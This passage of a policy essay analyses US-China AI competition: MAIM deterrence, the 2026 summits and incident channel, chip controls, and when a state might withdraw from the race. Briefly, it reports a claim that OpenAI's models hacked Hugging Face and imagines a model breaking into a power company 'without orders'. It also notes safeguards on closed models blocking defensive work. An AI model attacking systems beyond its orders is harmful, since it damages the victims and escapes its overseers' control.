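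Critics of MAIM mainly question whether it would work and whether it resembles nuclear deterrence. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford doubts that a state could see clearly how close its rival was, or count on stopping it. Jason Ross Arnold focuses on the first problem in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), arguing that a state could miss the signs and let its rival win, or misread them and perhaps start a war over a commercial data centre. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM would require a state to strike first, against a nuclear power that has attacked nobody.

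Hendrycks and his co-authors want rivals to stay open and exposed, but a government that thought an attack likely would have reason to bury its data centres, scatter them and keep quiet about its progress, all of which would make verification harder.

MAIM's one real advantage is that it needs no treaty. It may also help support one, because a state that could be bombed on a false suspicion of dashing for AI dominance has a strong reason to let inspectors verify that it isn't. This role is more modest than the one in the original proposal, and the treaty would still depend mostly on verification.

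Economic punishment is less dangerous, and the obvious way for Washington to impose it is to withhold chips. But a threat deters only if the punishment depends on what the other side does. The United States already denies China its best chips even though China is breaking no agreement, so it has less left to take away. It could still offer to relax those controls as a reward, step by step, while inspectors confirmed that China was keeping to a limit. The risk is that China could later break the limit and still have the chips.

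### Company staff and chief executives call for pacing

In the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development. The request is sensible, since no government could safely promise to slow down without those tools. It is also limited, because a government could grant it without slowing AI development.

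Their employers went further in September. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in an essay that developers should slow down to give safety research and institutions time to catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon backed him, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. On 23 September Amodei and Altman spoke to the United Nations Security Council. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Amodei proposed three steps. Countries would begin with narrow agreements that all of them could accept, for example not to use AI for biological weapons. They would next develop ways to check that other governments were keeping their word, and finally set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

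These companies may be in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each would slow down if the others did. But every firm gains when its rivals slow down, so a chief executive who felt no fear could make the same speech. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz warn that government intervention could mostly protect the leading firms and their profits. Roytburg notes that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification rules that Anthropic and OpenAI want. Clément Delangue, who runs the open-model platform Hugging Face, told the Council that OpenAI's models hacked his company over the summer. He said his team turned to an open Chinese model because the safeguards on closed American models stopped it from using them in its defence.

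One way to tell fear from self-interest is to see what the companies will accept for themselves. A firm that let outside evaluators monitor its unreleased models, and published their findings, would give up the secrecy that makes cheating worthwhile.

### The September summit

The two presidents were much less interested in slowing down. On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, before his talks with Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China took the same position, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Both men had rebuffed the technology industry's calls to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026).

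Xi sounded more cautious. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), he said that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. He also said they should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". One of his main requests that week was for the US to loosen its chip controls, so this was partly an argument about trade. Nothing in the account commits China to slowing its AI development.

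US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York before the summit and proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called the talks the countries' first dialogue on AI.

The summit turned the proposal into two short commitments. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", which would next meet "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, so the wording doesn't mean that the talks are about superintelligence in the usual sense. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both the White House statement and the one from China's State Council, which used nearly the same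 sentences but wrote "AI" throughout. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the dialogue and the channel without further detail.

Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. The United States and the Soviet Union were more specific in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to announce in advance certain missile launches towards the other's territory. China's record with hotlines is also worrying. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's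 call.

A channel of this kind could stop an accident from turning into a fight. If a Chinese model broke into an American power company without orders, Beijing could tell Washington before it treated the break-in as an attack. The channel would be much less useful for detecting cheating, because each government decides what to report, and reporting a runaway model would also reveal to the rival that the model existed. It might encourage restraint most by increasing the fear both sides share, if their officials regularly heard about each other's near misses.

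CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

### Chip controls and the Shenzhen summit

On 16 November, three days before the presidents met again, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round its chip controls by renting computing power abroad. Overseas data centres serving companies from China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users, as Tang reports, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will face extra licensing requirements. Johnson describes it as an interim final rule that greatly increases scrutiny of third-party data centres (*Commerce moves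 to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026).

The rule makes some Chinese training easier for Washington to see, since a list of end users shows who is renting large numbers of chips. But it gives Beijing no view of American labs, and it pushes Chinese developers towards domestic chips that foreigners can't count. Bessent said after the summit that China was ordering few of the H200 chips it is allowed to buy because it was building its own supply, which he thought was probably many years behind. If the controls slow China, they do so without its consent and give it no reason to hold back later.

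The presidents talked about AI again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he wouldn't allow strong regulation of AI.

The Chinese government's account doesn't mention guardrails. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It reports nothing Trump said about AI, and it doesn't mention the September dialogue or the incident channel. Only the US government reports an agreement, and its president says nobody defined it, so China doesn't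 yet have a commitment it could break.

On 20 November, Bessent gave a fuller version, saying both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This extends the November 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding could make a flash war less likely, but it only limits how armies use AI, so both countries can still develop it as fast as they like. Bessent himself said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The word "major" is also vague, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. An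 inspector who examined a drone's software after a strike couldn't tell whether a person had weighed the decision or just approved the system's recommendation.

| Step in 2026 | Shared fear | Means of seeing cheating | A response that hurts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Among employees | Asks governments to develop them | None |
| Company leaders' support for pacing, September | Among firms, if sincere | Amodei proposes them | None |
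| Dialogue and incident channel, September | Both governments accept that AI has risks | Only what each side chooses to report | None |
| US chip rule, 16 November | No | Shows Washington who rents chips abroad | Hurts China whether or not it shows restraint |
| "Minimum guardrails" and human control of military AI, 19 November | Some, without a definition | None | None |

A shared fear is the condition the two governments have come closest to meeting, but they are still some way off. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. A president who sees no such threat has no reason to slow down in any of the models, however good the inspections are. Xi's language is warmer, but a country that is behind gives up little by talking this way.

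Engineers in both countries could start testing verification tools, such as chip fingerprints or monitoring devices, on a small cluster now, without either government promising to slow down. If a serious accident later changed a leader's mind, the tools would be ready. If testing started only after the accident, the rivals might spend a year or more afraid of AI but unable to check on each other. The dialogue would be a natural place to arrange such a test. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where officials expect tariffs to be the main business.

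## When one state would step back alone

Without an agreement, a state could slow down or stop while its rival carried on. Critics usually treat this as self-defeating. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank quoted by Roussel and colleagues, argued in October 2025 that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed to Alibaba's plan to reach superintelligence, backed by more than $53 billion. Bauschard (*The Race to What?*, 2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a small lead in models would turn into military domination, and why people who fear this pay so little attention to factories, energy and alliances.

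Great powers have occasionally stepped back alone. In November 1969, more than two years before the Biological Weapons Convention, President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme and kept only defensive research. The Soviet Union continued its own programme and later expanded it. Nixon could stop because nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack and his advisers doubted that biological weapons would be much use in battle. A president who expected AGI to bring a decisive advantage would not have the same reassurance.

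### If racing is plainly suicidal

Bostrom describes two situations in which a rival might give up its own programme and rely on a US-based company whose shares it could buy. In the first, it has become overwhelmingly clear that racing to AGI carries an extreme risk of human extinction.

Because its rival is still building, the government must also think that withdrawing would make a catastrophe less likely, for example because the leading state would feel less hurried and spend more time on safety. If the government thought superintelligence would kill everyone however slowly anyone built it, it would achieve little by quitting and have more reason to sabotage the leading state.

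A simple calculation separates the two beliefs. Suppose two equal states are racing, and a state that withdraws gives up all chance of winning. As before, a safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. The table gives the value of *C* above which a state should withdraw even though its rival continues, for different claims on the rival's project. A one-fifth shareholding is realistically worth a 4% claim and optimistically worth a 20% claim. All the risk figures are invented.

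| Risk if both race | Risk if only the rival continues | No shares | Claim on 4% of the prize | Claim on 20% of the prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 28% | 17.5 | 16.8 | 13.8 |
| 30% | 20% | 3.5 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 90% | Never | Never | Never |

When the risk of catastrophe is 90%, winning is worth little, since the winner would probably not survive. Even a government that minded a catastrophe only half as much as it valued victory would then withdraw if doing so cut the risk by ten percentage points. Shares also make the largest proportional difference at this level of risk, which supports Bostrom's idea that they might change a state's decision. But if withdrawing doesn't reduce the risk, the state won't withdraw, however high *C* is or whatever stake it is offered.

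A state that withdraws from the race could change the danger much more if it is one of two leading states than if it is one of ten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race between firms and finds a critical number of competitors, below which firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. Above it, they race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off, presumably because the others would get there anyway.

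Leaders must also accept that the danger is real. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an article claiming that Washington and Beijing already do, though Trump's dismissal of the threat suggests otherwise. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants debated what would happen if China reached AGI before an American firm. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity were keener to act against China's progress. Warnings about AI could therefore change policy if leaders believe them.

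### If the leader is out of reach

In Bostrom's second situation, an American company is so far ahead that competing is obviously futile and would only leave less time for alignment work. To step back for this reason, a government would have to believe that it couldn't close the gap by theft, imitation or a lucky idea, and that it could accept whatever the leader did next.

Whether a gap will close depends on more than its present size. A RAND study models two competing economies to find when a temporary lead in AI becomes a lasting limit on the follower. It tracks gaps in AI quality, intensity of use and hardware, all of which affect one another. A leader with better AI might, for instance, earn more from it and buy more chips. If such feedback widens the gap by 30% a year while the follower closes 40% of it by copying, the gap shrinks by a tenth each year. If the leader guards its methods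 better and copying closes only 20%, the gap grows by a tenth each year and the follower never catches up.

By this test, China has little reason to give up, since its best models are only months behind despite its shortage of chips. Most other countries never entered the frontier race, so in a sense they have already conceded it.

A small chance of winning can be worth a lot if the prize is enormous. Suppose a state values winning at $10 trillion and must spend $30 billion a year for five years to compete. The total of $150 billion is 1.5% of the prize, so on cost alone the state should step back only if its chance of winning is below 1.5%. A claim on a fifth of the leader's prize raises that cut-off only to 1.9%.

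Danger is a stronger reason to step back than cost. If carrying on also added one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, and the state thought a catastrophe four times as bad as winning was good, it should give up when its chance of winning was below 5.5%. With the same claim on the leader's prize, the cut-off would be 6.9%. Bostrom is right to pair futility with danger, because few governments would concede so large a prize just to save money.

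### Do laggards give up or gamble?

Economists have long expected a competitor to give up once it falls far enough behind. Drew Fudenberg and three colleagues showed in 1983 that in some patent races even a tiny head start can drive a rival out. Suppose a patent is worth 100 and each step towards it costs 30. The leader needs two more steps and the follower three. Either firm would profit if it were alone, but the leader will finish first if it keeps going. The follower quits at once because it would be spending its money for nothing, and the leader can then slow down.

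Christopher Harris and John Vickers reached a similar result in 1985 for races without luck. When they added luck in 1987, followers no longer reliably dropped out. The leader tried harder than the follower, and both tried hardest when the gap was small. Fudenberg's team had also found that competition continues if the follower can leapfrog the leader.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited players online, paired them as rival technology companies and analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

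In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more. Two Safe players earned 1 unit each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. When an Unsafe player faced a Safe one, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player earned 0.6. After the fifth round, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

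Only players who won or tied the race risked a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in it. A player whose moves were all Unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the player's group, and that chance fell in proportion to the share of moves that were Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful with a 90% maximum than with a 60% one, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 90% and 60% groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later.

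The clearest pattern found in a further search was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a rival's Unsafe move raised the log-odds of an Unsafe reply by 0.607 for a player who had just played Safe at an average gap. That would raise a 50% chance to 65%.

The effect of falling behind was weaker. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their log-odds of choosing Unsafe by 0.296. If a level player had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, a player one step ahead would have a 43% chance and a player one step behind would have a 57% chance. The result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it was not significant (*p* = 0.113) when the analysis left out each player's first move. The pattern reversed after a player's own Unsafe move, when players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment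 therefore supports the idea that recklessness spreads between rivals much better than it supports the claim in the paper's title.

The rules also made gambling attractive. In a nine-round game with a maximum setback risk of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. A player who chose Unsafe once against a rival who always chose Safe would win by half a step, face a 10% risk of a setback and get 99 units on average. Players could fall at most half a step further behind in each round. The experiment couldn't test whether players give up when they are far behind, because nobody was far behind and nobody could drop out.

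States differ from these players in ways that could make them more or less willing to step back. The players were strangers with an average age of 28 who had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake. A cabinet has advisers and intelligence reports, but also generals and voters who hate to lose. The biggest difference is that only a winning player could suffer a setback, and it hurt nobody else, whereas a state that lost the race to superintelligence could still be destroyed by the winner's accident.

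### Why a cautious leader can tempt a follower

The old theory and the new experiment mostly concern different kinds of laggard, or state that is behind in the race. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned how to make it safer. A laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds back unless it catches up. A laggard that is close behind and very hostile cuts corners to gamble for an advantage. If it catches up, the shared risk falls because it no longer needs to gamble.

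When the leader slows down for safety, racing becomes more attractive to the laggard, which has less ground to make up. This is how the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call subversion arises. For a laggard with a 12% chance of winning if both states are equally careful, and a *C* of 2, racing rather than pausing is worth about 9% of the prize if the leader pauses and about 6% if the leader races. If racing cost the laggard 7% of the prize, it would race only if the leader paused.

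The size of the gap can reverse this. A laggard with only a 1% chance would gain about 1.4% of the prize by racing against a careful leader. Roussel and colleagues assume that a state loses nothing by racing, so their laggard would race even for that small gain. If racing instead meant losing the equivalent of 1.5% of the prize, the distant laggard would give up, while the one with a 12% chance would still race. An easy way to catch up, such as stealing the leader's model weights, would bring the distant laggard back into the race.

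A leader that wants to slow down should first make its weights hard to steal. It could also offer the laggard something in return for holding back. In an early draft on technology sharing, Stafford and Trager (2022) find that when the rewards are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A leader may not be able to promise credibly that it will keep paying a laggard that has stopped. Sharing technology instead lets the laggard threaten to resume racing if the leader breaks the deal. Neither side needs perfect monitoring for the arrangement to work.

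### Leaving the frontier with a way back

A lagging state can keep a similar threat without a deal if it stops building frontier AI but keeps what it would need to resume. Japan has done something like this with nuclear weapons. It has the plutonium and engineers to build a bomb but has chosen not to.

A state that expects to use AI well may accept second place. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller suggests that China might be content as a "fast follower". It would let the Americans reach AGI first, learn what it could through espionage, and expect to put the technology to better use. China would then have little reason to attack American labs, because it would be damaging the source of its own progress. James Fearon argues in the same volume that the greatest military gains may go to whoever uses AGI to reorganise its arms industry, a task that depends at least as much on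 politics and organisation as on the AI. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) likewise treats AI competition as several contests and puts resilience at the centre of national strategy. A state could drop out of the contest for the best model and still compete to build robots or to use AI throughout its economy.

To be able to rejoin the race later, a state needs chips, current open-weight models and people who can train new ones. The people matter most. Suppose a state has a frontier-sized cluster and stops enlarging it. On the estimates used earlier, spending on leading models grows 2.4-fold a year, and better methods halve the computing needed for a given result every eight months. If chip prices stayed the same and the state kept up with the methods, it would fall another five and a half months behind each year. If it didn't keep up with the methods, it would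 fall a full year further behind each year. Open-weight models would narrow the gap between the models it could use and the best ones, but wouldn't teach its engineers everything about training the next one. The best engineers may also leave for countries where they can work at the frontier.

A state in this position would be about 11 months behind after two years. It might catch up if progress stayed at today's pace. But if the leader's capability began to double every month, an 11-month lead would make the leader about 2,000 times as capable, and resuming the programme would no longer let the state catch up. It would have to notice the acceleration and resume early. Rivals who saw that it had kept chips and skilled staff in reserve might doubt that it had stepped back at all.

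Domestic politics could also end a withdrawal. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president competes with both China and the opposition party, with an election every four years. A pause might lose votes even if it reduced the danger to everyone, especially if a Chinese lab announced a breakthrough during the campaign.

### Preparing for either side to win

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should prepare to avoid disaster whichever country reaches AGI first. They worry that an all-out race, driven by the belief that the winner will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, could itself lead to war. They draw on changes that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. For example, a country whose missile submarines could survive a first strike didn't have to launch its weapons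 at the first alarm.

Their strategy is mainly for the United States to make its AI industry harder to cripple and to develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. Mueller's earlier chapter lists possible protections for the industry: intercepting attacks, hiding or hardening facilities, and spreading spare capacity among allies so that no single loss would disable the industry. But a state pays for most of this in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. Some attacks on AI, such as hacking, are also so cheap that a rival might try them even with little hope of success.

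The preparations in AGI Rideout would also make withdrawal less frightening, although the paper doesn't ask the United States to withdraw or slow down, and Frelinger and Mueller want to avoid disrupting American progress. Suppose again that power and standing make up 60% of the prize. If good defences preserved a third of that for the state that came second, the winner's advantage would fall from 1 to 0.8. A claim on 20% of the whole prize would have the same effect, but a host government could cancel the claim, whereas it would have to defeat the defences.

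A state would step back alone only if it could survive coming second. In his chapter, Mueller assumed that AGI wouldn't arrive before the 2030s and that economies and armies would need more than a few years to absorb it. That would give a state time to adapt its defences, but a fast intelligence explosion might leave it only months.

Hardening the data centres would also weaken deterrence by sabotage, which works only if rivals can still stop a state that tries to dominate them. If Washington protected its labs and kept racing, Beijing might conclude that it had to act before the work was finished. Washington could offer some reassurance by protecting power grids, hospitals and military communications before the data centres where it trains its most advanced models.
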